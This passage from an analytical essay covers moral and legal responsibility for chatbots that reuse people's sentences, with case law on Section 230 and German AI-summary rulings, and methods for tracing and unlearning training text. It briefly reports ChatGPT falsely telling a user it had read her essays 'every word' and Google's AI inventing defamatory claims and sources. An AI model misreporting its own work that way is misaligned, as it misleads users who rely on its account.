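A related dispute is whether a chatbot can make an assertion at all. Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements in *AI assertion* (2025). The system's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a language model fails the first requirement before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for correctness may let it meet the first, but it still fails the second. According to Löhr, their reason is that such a system has no interests, so losing credibility isn't bad for it.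 In a 2025 lecture, Schlangen also argued that language models can't make assertions, because assertion requires personhood, which they lack.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find such objections weighty but think the case for chatbot assertion also deserves to be taken seriously. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe.

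A company can be responsible when its chatbot's sentence misleads someone, even if the company didn't assert the sentence, just as a landlord can be responsible for an injury on a broken stair. Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, and can be true or false, even if the chatbot has no intentions. ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it was reading her essays, "every word", when it had not retrieved them. That was false whether or not it counted as an assertion, and it could have misled her into sending the wrong essays to an agent.

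Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates the opposite of a responsibility gap. This seems closer to the truth for reused sentences, because the collector, the developer and the operator may all have made choices that led to a harmful reply. The danger is that each will blame another.

### Does a named author narrow the gap?

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an online essay, argues that readers care about the mind behind the words, and that generated text lacks the mental elements they are looking for. A retrieved sentence did come from a human mind, but its author was addressing somebody else. This matters on Löhr's account of obligations, because the woman with diabetes owed the truth to her friend, and the chatbot's user has no claim on her.

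Retrieval does narrow the gap in a different way, by weakening the operator's excuses. The operator could have read the sentence before any user received it, which is impossible with a newly generated one. A stored human sentence is therefore a reason to hold the operator more responsible, even though it may tempt people to blame the writer. It may also tempt the operator to deny responsibility, since "one of our users wrote it" would be an easy excuse. Denying responsibility was another of the six responses that Pi and colleagues identified when people challenged AI systems.

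### How reuse can wrong the writer

The original speaker may even be a victim of the reuse. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory of contextual integrity helps explain why. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. These norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. If a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem in confidence and the doctor tells the patient's employer, the doctor wrongs the patient by passing the same information to a different recipient on different terms.

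Suppose a woman writes to her boyfriend, "I couldn't sleep after you left, the flat felt so empty." The message contains no name or address, and nothing shameful. If a companion chatbot sends her words to a stranger who is flirting with it, a commercial service is using her private affection. By Nissenbaum's standard, this wrongs her even if nobody can identify her and she never finds out. The women whose messages filled Iruda's reply bank could make the same complaint.

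The theory doesn't rule out every reuse of a message in a new setting. Reusing "I'm on my way" conveys almost nothing about anyone, unlike the message about the empty flat, which is about one woman's feelings on one night. Nissenbaum also allows a change of recipient when the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one.

A writer can also have a complaint that has little to do with privacy. The person who encouraged a friend to visit Portugal would presumably be horrified to learn that the same words had encouraged a suicide. Even if no personal information reached anyone, the operator would have used the writer's words for something the writer would never have supported.

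### Recorded answers and taught insults

Dimensions in Testimony, a USC Shoah Foundation project, avoids most of these problems. Holocaust survivors spend days answering questions on camera, and a program later selects the recording that best fits a visitor's question. The survivors know strangers will hear their answers, and visitors can see who is speaking. Each survivor is both the author and principal of what they recorded.

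The survivors still don't control which recording a visitor sees. Suppose a visitor asks whether a survivor's sister lived through the war. She didn't, but the program plays a "yes" that he recorded in answer to a different question. He told the truth, but the visitor now believes, apparently on his word, that she survived. The people who built and run the system are responsible for matching that answer to that question, especially after the survivor has died and can no longer correct the mistake.

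With SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot, the original speaker can deserve much of the blame. Users teach it by entering a message and the reply it should give. Someone who teaches it to answer a classmate's name with an insult knows that a machine will repeat the insult and has chosen the message that will trigger it. That person meets both conditions of responsibility, although a young child may understand the consequences less well than an adult.

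The company is responsible too, because it invites strangers to write replies and then distributes them. In 2017, after schools in Ireland warned parents that children were using SimSimi to bully one another, the company blocked access from the country, which shows that it had control over the service. The bully is no less to blame, since two parties can both be fully responsible for the same harm.

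### Koko's borrowed sympathy

Koko, a peer-support service on messaging apps, is harder to judge. Its users described a stressful situation, and other users sent supportive replies. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) describes how Koko's chatbot also began to answer some posts by reusing old replies.

The bank held 72,785 posts and 339,983 replies. The researchers had left out replies that users rated bad, content that Koko's moderation system had quarantined, and invitations to chat elsewhere. For each new post, the system searched for similar old ones, first by keyword and then by meaning. If one was close enough, the chatbot sent one of the well-rated replies that the old post had received. The researchers set the similarity threshold so that about 10% of posts would get a match.

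The chatbot introduced these replies with the words "While you wait for responses, I may have an idea that might help". It did not tell users that the idea came from another person. Over about a month in 2016, users rated 79.2% of its 3,770 replies "good" or "ok" and the other 784 "bad". They rated new replies from other users significantly higher.

Some of the failures came from details true only of the original conversation. One user who lacked confidence with a girl he liked received a reply written for a girl, in which the writer mentioned being "a guy". The chatbot also reused first-person accounts, including one from someone who had struggled with an eating disorder. That writer had disclosed an illness to comfort one particular person, but in the chatbot's message the disclosure had no principal, meaning no one who stood behind what it said.

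By Nissenbaum's standard, Koko's reuse was milder than Iruda's. The sentence stayed within the same anonymous service and reached another person in distress, so it arguably served its writer's purpose. But the writers probably did not foresee this reuse. Koko said in its terms that it might use people's usage data "in aggregate form", as a statistical measure, and that description does not easily fit a whole message sent to a stranger.

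Koko also had the safer option of having its chatbot only confirm that it had passed a post on to the community, as it had done before. Koko chose instead to send sympathetic replies taken from other people's words to users who were mostly young (their average age in a later survey was 18), so it was responsible for the mismatches even though it could not predict each one.

In January 2018, the researchers tested whether people react differently when they think a machine has replied. All 1,284 participants received replies that other users had written for them. About two-thirds saw the usual notice that someone had replied. The others read, "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought." Of those who saw the usual notice, 60.6% rated the reply "good", compared with 51.6% of those who saw the robot message. Given the sample sizes, the true difference is plausibly between about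 3 and 15 percentage points.

The replies came from the same source, so the notice itself must have lowered the ratings. But the notice was apologetic, which Morris and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the result. The finding still suggests that operators have a reason to hide a machine's part in a reply, at least when the reply is meant to offer sympathy.

Neither notice would have been accurate for the system that ran in 2016. "Someone replied to your post" would have hidden that the writer had never seen the post, and "I'm just a robot" hid that a person had written the words. An honest notice might have read, "Someone wrote this to another person who had a similar problem." The researchers did not test how users would have rated a reply introduced that way.

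## Legal liability for repeating and for composing

The operator could still be liable for a reply even if a notice truthfully says that someone else wrote the words. Suppose Anna falsely accuses Dr Hale of faking patients' test results. Under the common law, the judge-made law that the United States shares with England and many other countries, anyone who repeats the accusation can be liable as if they had made it first. Adding "Anna told me" is no excuse in itself, because Dr Hale may lose patients either way.

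The accusation is defamatory because it damages her reputation. In an American court, she would generally have to show that it was false, that it was about her, that it reached at least one other person and that the defendant was at fault in some way. Lawyers call reaching another person "publication", and a chatbot's reply to a single user can count.

### Repeaters and distributors

Courts are more lenient with bookshops, newsstands and libraries, which can't check everything they pass on. According to the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, someone who merely delivers another person's defamatory material is liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that it is defamatory. A bookshop is normally not liable until somebody points out the false passage, but it may be liable if it then keeps selling the book.

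A court would probably treat a retrieval chatbot's reply as repetition of the stored sentence, although none seems to have ruled on such a chatbot. The operator might ask for the same leniency as a bookshop, since perhaps nobody at the company has read the sentence. But a bookshop's customer chooses the book and can see who wrote it, whereas the chatbot chooses the sentence and presents it as its own reply. Any such leniency would no longer protect the operator once someone complained. The operator can delete the sentence from its bank within minutes, so it would have little excuse for sending it again.

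Under the Restatement, the original speaker is also liable for the harm a repetition causes if they authorised it, intended it or should reasonably have expected it. This would cover someone who teaches SimSimi to call a teacher a thief, but rarely someone who texted the same accusation to a friend, although the text itself may be defamatory.

### What Section 230 protects

American courts at first struggled to apply these rules to online services. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review the material before it appeared. In 1995 a New York state court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it removed some offensive posts, which exposed it to liability for the ones it missed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, recounts in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026)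 that Congress feared such rulings would discourage services from moderating at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another "information content provider" supplied. That term covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. In a ruling of 3 November, the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) restates the usual test. The protection applies if:

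1. the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker;
3. the information came from another content provider.

An online chatbot will normally meet the first condition, and a defamation claim will normally meet the second. Most disputes about chatbots therefore depend on who provided the information.

Where Section 230 applies, it overrides the repetition rule and, according to *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the distributor rule too. In *Zeran*, another appeals court held that a service keeps its protection even if it knew about the defamatory posts, so a website can be less exposed to liability than a bookshop. Dr Hale could still sue Anna if she could find her.

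A retrieval chatbot also selects the sentence it repeats, and courts disagree about whether selecting content removes Section 230 protection. In the November case, a woman argued that Instagram's recommendation algorithms had encouraged connections between sex traffickers and vulnerable people. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her trafficking claim, and that she could not get around the law by blaming the algorithms instead of the content they spread. The ruling is not a binding precedent, but it follows earlier ones that are. The appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had recommended a video of a choking challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect.

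If a court applied the reasoning in *Anderson* to a ranker, the operator could be liable for sending a sentence even if the ranker copied every word of it. But Instagram and TikTok show who posted each item, so neither ruling concerned a service that presents other people's sentences as its own.

### Quoted, retrieved and generated text

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley's *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) is the fullest analysis of how Section 230 applies to different designs. They expect systems that only quote to have the best chance of protection, because courts have long protected search engines that do the same.

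In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google over a search result. The extract under the link ran together two neighbouring entries on a web page, so his name appeared directly after the words "indecency with a child". An appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, since all the text came from the page. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a business owner sued the review site over a bad review and the star rating next to it. The Ninth Circuit held that a service loses its protection only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Yelp had not, because the stars only summarised its users' ratings.

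Henderson and colleagues think a misleading quotation might fail this test. When someone asked Google what to do if a person has a seizure, Google displayed a list that a medical website had given as things not to do. Every word came from the website, but Google's extraction reversed the meaning. A court might find that this reversal, not the website's text, caused any resulting harm.

The same problem arises if a chatbot takes the sentence "You should do it", originally said about a holiday, and sends it to someone who has written about suicide. The original speaker supplied the words, but the operator's system put them into the conversation that made them dangerous. By the reasoning in the seizure example, Section 230 should not protect the operator. This argument might fail, though, because the court in *O'Kroley* protected an extract that was misleading in much the same way, and the Ninth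 Circuit protects services that match content to users.

For retrieval-augmented generation, Henderson and colleagues expect a complicated inquiry into how much of the answer came from the retrieved text and how much the model added. A summary that stays close to its source resembles a search extract. But the model can also add a claim that appears in none of the sources, and a link beside that claim can make matters worse by suggesting that a reputable source supports it. Google's advice to put glue on pizza would be a borderline case, since it repeated a recipe from Reddit in a serious tone that the original lacked.

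They think Section 230 is unlikely to protect replies that a generative model composes, because the model creates new content. Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 hearing, and the two politicians who drafted Section 230 have also suggested it. Some commentators, including the lawyer Jess Miers, argue that protection should be broader because models derive their output from other people's text.

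If a generative model has memorised a defamatory sentence from its training text and repeats it word for word, the operator can argue that another person provided the sentence. Memorisation harms privacy, but here it would help the operator's defence. The operator would have to show that the sentence was in the training text and that the match was not a coincidence, which would take the kind of evidence that a regurgitation audit produces. Similarly, if a user pastes an accusation into the chat and the model repeats it, the user arguably provided the information.

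When a company pays people to write model answers for safety training, the chatbot's replies may look more like the company's own speech. Ratings that users give without the company's direction are less likely to have this effect. Henderson and colleagues see a conundrum here, because companies may then have a legal incentive to rely on material from users, who may try to manipulate the model, instead of safer examples written for the company. They oppose blanket immunity for AI systems partly because of such incentives, but they also warn against very broad liability.

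### Private messages and *Batzel v. Smith*

A copied sentence may fall outside Section 230 if its writer never meant it for publication. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), Robert Smith, a handyman, had worked at the home of Ellen Batzel, a lawyer. He emailed a museum security network, alleging that she had inherited paintings the Nazis had stolen. Ton Cremers, who ran the network, made small changes and sent the email to his subscribers. Smith later said he had never expected Cremers to send it out.

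The Ninth Circuit held that choosing and lightly editing the email did not make Cremers its creator. But it held that Section 230 protected him only if a reasonable person in his position would have concluded that Smith had provided the email for publication on the internet. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide that question. One judge, dissenting in part, would have denied protection to anyone who actively selected an item for publication. The Ninth Circuit has since overruled *Batzel* on other grounds.

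No court seems to have applied the test to a reply bank, so what follows is an inference. SimSimi would pass easily, because its users write replies for the chatbot to send to others. A bank of public forum posts should pass too, although the writers provided them to the forum and not to the chatbot's operator. Cleverbot is harder to judge, because its operator could not assume that every visitor knows the chatbot reuses their lines.

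An American company that built a bank of messages like Iruda's could probably not rely on Section 230 if its chatbot repeated a woman's false accusation against her doctor. Copying her exact words would not help, because the test depends on why she provided them. No reasonable operator could conclude that people who submitted private chats for analysis, or their partners, were offering the messages for publication.

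Section 230 also does not affect some laws, including those on communications privacy and intellectual property. An operator that copies private messages could therefore face privacy claims, as Scatter Lab did in South Korea, or copyright claims, even if it had a complete defence to defamation claims.

### Advertisements that Meta helped to write

Several American rulings in 2026 dealt with AI-generated text or with the nature of Section 230. A federal district court in northern California applied Section 230 to such text most directly in *Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March. The plaintiffs had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They said the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text and images for an advertiser's message.

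Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the idea, but the generated language was "still the creation of Meta." He assumed the plaintiffs' account was true, as judges do at this stage, so he did not find that Meta had written any of the false statements.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, holding that Section 230 protected Meta. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent advertisements, not that its tools had written them. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests one way to read *Bouck*, which is that Section 230 covers text that a model copies word for word from a user or an index, but not text that it creates. On that reading, the operator of a retrieval chatbot would be better protected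 than the operator of a generative one.

Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June, because a federal statute bars certain investor lawsuits based on state law. The plaintiffs had brought their case within that statute by arguing that Meta had helped to write the false statements. In July another judge in the same district reached the same conclusion in two related cases. These dismissals concern securities law and don't reject Seeborg's reasoning about generated text, but no appeals court has reviewed that reasoning in *Bouck*.

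The March ruling also touched on whether a company knows about something that only its software has checked. Meta said that an automated system had reviewed the advertisements, so no person had seen the warning signs. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to rely on software and could not use that choice to claim ignorance. Goldman finds this treatment superficial, since companies now leave much of their screening to machines. The question could matter a lot for chatbots. If a safety classifier flags a stored sentence as a probable accusation and nobody acts on it, a court would have to decide whether the operator had reason to know about it.

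### Starbuck's case against Google

*Bouck* concerned fraud. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and film-maker, sued Google for defamation over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. The statements included false reports of sexual assault, a criminal record and a shooting. He says the tools also invented sources for them.

On 24 July 2026, a Delaware state court judge rejected three arguments and refused Google's request to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

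Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication, because he had not said who received the statements or in what circumstances. Starbuck answered that two people had approached him about such claims and that, according to a reply from Google's own AI, it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call its AI unreliable and then rely on that figure. Adams held that the figure was at least possible, which is all that Delaware requires at this stage. The figure is weak evidence because a chatbot can invent statistics, and Google's own records should be more reliable.

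The second dispute was about fault. Both sides accepted for the time being that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Starbuck says he had complained publicly since December 2023, and that Google's legal department received two letters from him shortly before the first of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters but accepted that they might have identified the same falsehoods. Google also argued that Starbuck had not properly claimed any damage, but the judge found his account of emotional distress sufficient.

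Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had seen the evidence before ruling, while nobody had yet established which warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also does not require the recipient to have believed the statement.

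The ruling leaves the main questions about AI and defamation open. Google accepted, for the purposes of its request, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether Starbuck's claims would succeed. None of Google's three arguments relied on Section 230, so the decision does not settle whether that law protects generated text.

### A defence that takes longer to use

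On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided what kind of protection Section 230 gives. Meta faced thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in young people. A district judge let many of the claims go ahead, and Meta tried to appeal immediately, arguing that Section 230 spares a company from going through a lawsuit at all.

The court disagreed, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not immunity from suit. A company that fails to get a claim dismissed therefore normally has to wait for the final judgment before it can appeal. Another federal appeals court had ruled the same way in 2016. The decision affects when a company can appeal but doesn't change which content Section 230 covers.

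Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticises the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, arguing that it makes early dismissal harder for small services as well as large ones. The cost of a longer case could push a small chatbot operator into settling when it would have won. But a longer case also gives claimants more opportunity to see the operator's records. Those records may show whether the chatbot copied or composed a reply, which could decide whether Section 230 applies.

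### Google's summaries in Munich

German courts don't apply Section 230, but European law gives some protection to services that merely host other people's content. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, requires search engines to act only once they receive a specific complaint about an obvious violation.

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), refused to extend that leniency to Google's AI Overviews (case 26 O 869/26). Two related publishing companies had found that searching for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which Google itself suggested, produced a summary that began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. The summary also linked the publishers to other companies with which, according to their sworn statement, they had no connection.

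Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, and that the links made this clear to users. The court replied that the summary used its own words and structure, confirmed the user's suspicion, listed the features of the supposed scam and recommended what to do. Above all, the summary contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Its main source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers. The court therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement, since only Google controls the system that wrote it.

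Google also said that users know they shouldn't trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court reasoned that whoever makes a statement is still responsible for it even if readers can check it. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which many people read without reading the article. The summary was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

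Google then asked for the leniency that search engines receive. LG München I explained that search engines receive it because people could hardly use the internet without them and because a search company can't easily investigate whether a stranger's page is lawful. Neither reason applies to the summaries, since people can search without them and Google can compare its own text with the pages it used. The court left open whether Google has to make this comparison before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained on 2 February and Google had not made it even then.

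The court was also concerned that the publishers might have no remedy against anyone if Google were liable only for obviously unlawful claims. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners never made the false claims.

Google pointed out that some customers had complained online about unanswered enquiries and digital content they had paid for but not received. The court held that anonymous reviews did not prove these claims. It also held that Google had made the claims its own by rewording them, since the sentences in the summary did not appear word for word in the reviews. The second holding matters most for systems that paraphrase, because it suggests that an operator can become responsible for a claim even if its system invented none of it.

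The court refused to ban two of the statements the publishers objected to. The publishers had not shown that one of them, a claim that they worked with a particular company, was false, and the other did not appear in the summaries. Google had said the summaries no longer contained the disputed text, but the court thought the system might produce it again. The interim order forbids Google to repeat certain statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order did not require proof of fault, and the court awarded no damages.

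### A different answer in Berlin

Four days later, on 1 June, the Regional Court Berlin II rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims about AI-generated search results (case 52 O 62/26). According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, the court reasoned that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites and that the search company only provides the technical means of processing the information. The court therefore did not treat the summary as the company's own commercial communication.

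Grünecker considers the Berlin approach more realistic and warns that the Munich one could lead companies to block too much. But the two courts answered different legal questions. A company can make a false statement about a business without using a trademark to promote anything of its own, so both rulings could be right.

The Munich and Berlin rulings do conflict on what users understand. The Munich court's view seems more convincing, at least for the summaries it examined. A user may well realise that a summary draws on other websites and still assume that those websites support it, which in the Munich case they did not. Grünecker does not report how closely the text in the Berlin case followed its sources. Knowing that would help show whether the courts really disagree. Both are lower courts, and neither binds the other.

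### One accusation in three replies

Suppose somebody posts the false accusation against Dr Hale on a public forum, and a user later asks a chatbot whether she is a good doctor. The table compares how courts might treat three possible replies under these rules. No court has decided a case exactly like this.

| Reply | Section 230 in the United States | The Munich court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
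| A forum user wrote, "Dr Hale fakes her patients' test results." (with a link to the post) | Probably protects the operator | Probably a search result, so the operator has to act only after a complaint about an obvious violation |
| "Dr Hale fakes her patients' test results." | May protect the operator, because someone else provided the words | Possibly the operator's own statement |
| "Dr Hale falsified patients' results and has lost her licence." | Does not protect the claim about the licence | The operator's own statement |

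Under the common-law repetition rule alone, all three replies could make the operator liable. The link in the first reply helps the user judge the accusation, but Dr Hale's reputation still suffers. Section 230 makes the biggest difference to this first reply, because it resembles the search results that American courts already protect. The operator could weaken its position by adding to the quotation, because a court could treat an opening such as "Yes, there are serious concerns" as the operator's own words.

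The second reply is what a typical retrieval chatbot would send. Section 230 does not require a service to name the writer, and the accusation makes the reply defamatory whether or not the writer is named. The operator therefore has a good argument for immunity in the Ninth Circuit, but a weaker one in a court that treats recommendations as a company's own speech. If the sentence came from a private chat instead of a public forum, the argument would probably fail under *Batzel*.

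The missing name could matter more in Germany. German courts decide whether a search company has adopted someone else's content by considering whether a reasonable user would think the company has taken responsibility for it. The user in this example sees only a flat statement from the chatbot. In Goffman's terms, Section 230 depends mainly on who the author is, while the German test depends on who appears to be the principal. Someone outside the company wrote the words in an unmarked copy, but the company may appear to be their principal. This prediction is uncertain because the Munich summaries were not copies and the Federal Court of Justice urges caution before concluding that a company has adopted other people's content.

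The third reply carries the greatest legal risk for the operator. The forum user never mentioned a licence, so the chatbot added that claim. Section 230 would not cover it under the analysis by Henderson and colleagues or under Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers the reworded accusation, but Dr Hale could avoid that question by suing only over the licence claim. In Munich, the rewording alone might make the operator responsible.

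She would still have to prove fault to win damages in the United States, but as a private person she would usually need to show only carelessness, such as failing to compare the reply with the post it came from. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes might help the operator, as it helped OpenAI, but it would help less if the operator had already received a complaint about the same claim.

Copying a sentence helps an operator's defense only if the operator can prove it copied. To argue that someone else provided the accusation, the operator needs a record of where the sentence came from. To answer *Batzel*, it may also need to show the terms on which the writer provided it. If the reply bank contains only the text of each sentence, the operator may be unable to prove the source or the terms.

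## Tracing, correcting and deleting a reused sentence

An operator that can't trace a sentence to its source can do little for the person who wrote it. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a user, "I'm on nights at the animal hospital in Mangwon-dong all week." He sends a screenshot to his friend Sora, a veterinary nurse, who sent those words to her boyfriend two years ago. She wants to know how the chatbot got them, and she wants it to stop sending them.

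South Korean law lets people ask a company to correct or delete their personal data. So does the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with exceptions. Both laws cover only information about an identifiable person. Sora's sentence probably qualifies, because someone could work out who she is from it.

### A complaint about a reply bank

If the chatbot retrieved the sentence, the operator can trace it with four records. The entries here are invented.

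| Record | Entry for Sora's sentence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence identifier | 48201377 | Which entry in the bank the chatbot sent |
| Source | A chat that account 90417 submitted on 3 May 2024 | How the operator got the sentence |
| Consent | The account holder accepted the terms; nothing from the other person | Whether the writer agreed to this use |
| Time sent | 14 replies, with the time and conversation of each | Who received it |

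The log of the friend's conversation gives the identifier, and the identifier leads to the source.

Confirming that Sora wrote the sentence takes more care. Her boyfriend submitted the chat, so her name isn't on the customer list. She can show the operator the message on her phone, and the operator can compare its date and the messages around it with the stored chat. The operator should tell her only whether they match, because otherwise a stalker could claim the sentence as his own and learn who wrote it. The operator could also delete the sentence first and check later, since losing one sentence out of 100 million would make almost no difference to it.

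These records create a privacy risk because they link sentences to people, which pseudonymisation is meant to prevent. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping the links in a separate database that few employees can open.

Deleting the entry from the live bank stops the chatbot from sending it, but copies may remain in:

- other entries with slightly different spelling or punctuation;
- the search index, whose vectors may hold enough information to reconstruct a short sentence;
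- the original chat, from which the next update could import the sentence again;
- logs of the 14 conversations, especially if the operator adds its chatbot's own conversations to the bank, as XiaoIce's builders did;
- test sets and shared code, such as the files Scatter Lab left on GitHub;
- backups;
- the trained ranker, and any generative model that learned from the same chats.

Removing one sentence from a backup is awkward, so operators commonly let old backups expire and keep a list of deleted identifiers, which they use to repeat the deletions whenever they restore a backup. The list won't help if the same chat arrives again through another app, because the sentence will get a new identifier. The operator can catch it by storing a keyed hash, a code computed from the sentence with a secret key and useless to anyone without that key. This works only if the sentence is identical, because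 changing a single letter produces a different code.

The ranker is less of a worry than it sounds because it can only rank what is in the bank, so it can't send Sora's sentence to anyone once the sentence has been deleted. It may still give the sentence an unusually high score, which someone with access to the scores could treat as weak evidence that the ranker learned from her chat. Rankers take fairly little compute to train, so the operator could retrain its ranker on the cleaned data every few months.

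The operator can check that the sentence is gone by searching the bank and the index for it and resending the messages that triggered it. The operator should repeat the search after every import and every restored backup.

A false sentence needs correcting as well as deleting. If the chatbot has told 14 people that Dr Hale fakes test results, they may go on believing it. The operator can use the record of when the chatbot sent the sentence to send each of them a correction. In Sora's case, however, a follow-up message would only draw attention to where she works.

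### Searching the training text

A reply written by a generative model trained on the same chats has no identifier, so the operator has to search the training text for its words.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their training data. For one of the models it covers 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply of some 450 tokens, because the developers have sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it. The program can then look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It works in five steps:

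1. Find the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The program multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens, and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the reply (rounded up).
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
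4. Merge overlapping stretches, and extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the user's message and the reply.

The second step favours long stretches with rare words, so it would choose "animal hospital in Mangwon-dong" over "I'm on". It keeps up to 23 stretches from a 450-token reply, but only one from a reply as short as Sora's sentence.

The tool displays the text around each match. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that this could expose personal information in the training data. For private chats, the operator would have to run the search itself and tell Sora the result.

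### Why a match is not a cause

A match shows that the words were in the training text, but not that the model wrote them because of the matching passage. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a tracing tool found the same words in at least ten training documents. The model might have learned the fact from any of them, or from others that worded it differently.

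The effect of a passage z on a reply y to a context x is

log p(y | x, trained on D) − log p(y | x, trained on D without z)

where D is the whole training text. If the result is well above zero, the passage made the reply more likely. Calculating it exactly means training the model twice. Researchers have developed ways to estimate it, and *TRAK* (2023) applies one to facts that a language model got right only after further training. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider an older family of such methods, influence functions, too expensive for trillions of tokens, which is why they match text instead.

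In Sora's case a match would still be strong evidence, because two people are unlikely to write that exact sentence independently. But the matching copy might not be the one the model learned from. If her boyfriend had forwarded her message to his sister, the model could have learned the sentence from that chat.

Failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code whose variables the researchers had renamed. Each new name broke the match, and for longer extracts the tool's score for ranking the true source highly was about 30 to 45 points below that of a method better suited to such changes. The tool would miss a reworded sentence such as "I'm doing the late shift at a vet's" for the same reason.

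### Retraining, unlearning and blocking

Deleting Sora's chat from the training text doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The reliable remedy is to train a new model without the chat. This is so expensive that an operator would probably hold deletion requests until it next planned to train a model, and keep the old one in use until then.

Unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. A simple version trains the model to reduce

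log p(text to forget) − λ log p(text to keep)

so that the unwanted text becomes less probable and the rest does not. The weight λ determines how strongly the training protects the model's other abilities. The aim is to match a model that never saw the text, not to push the probability as low as possible. If a model finds Sora's sentence far less likely than similar sentences, that in itself suggests someone asked for its removal. *QUAIL* (2026) therefore compares unlearned models with one retrained from scratch.

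Unlearned text often comes back. One cause is quantisation, which operators use to make a model smaller by storing each parameter less precisely. With N bits per parameter, the gap between neighbouring values is

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2ᴺ

If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, four-bit compression divides that range into intervals 0.125 wide. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.30 to 0.31, both values fall into the same interval, so the compressed parameter is the same as it would have been without unlearning. Unlearning tends to make small changes like this because large ones would damage the model's other abilities. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before four-bit compression and 83% after it. An operator that compresses a model to save memory could therefore undo its own unlearning.

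Other tests recover text without compression. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes two simple methods, which are sampling many answers instead of taking the most probable one and repeating the important words in the question. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers trained unlearned models on the forgotten text again. Models that had unlearned it by three common methods regained it quickly. The researchers' own method resisted longer but fell short of retraining. Because this test gives the model the forgotten text, only the speed of recovery is informative. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that also process images, uses a stricter test that retrains the model only on related information, never on the test questions and answers.

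The newer methods in *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) do better, and their deletions largely survived four-bit compression. But their designers knew about that attack in advance, so the results are weak evidence that the methods would resist a new one. Common tests also involve removing whole collections, such as news articles, books or facts about invented authors, and may not predict what happens to one line from a private chat.

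The operator should therefore test Sora's sentence directly, before and after unlearning, with thousands of tries and several different prompts.

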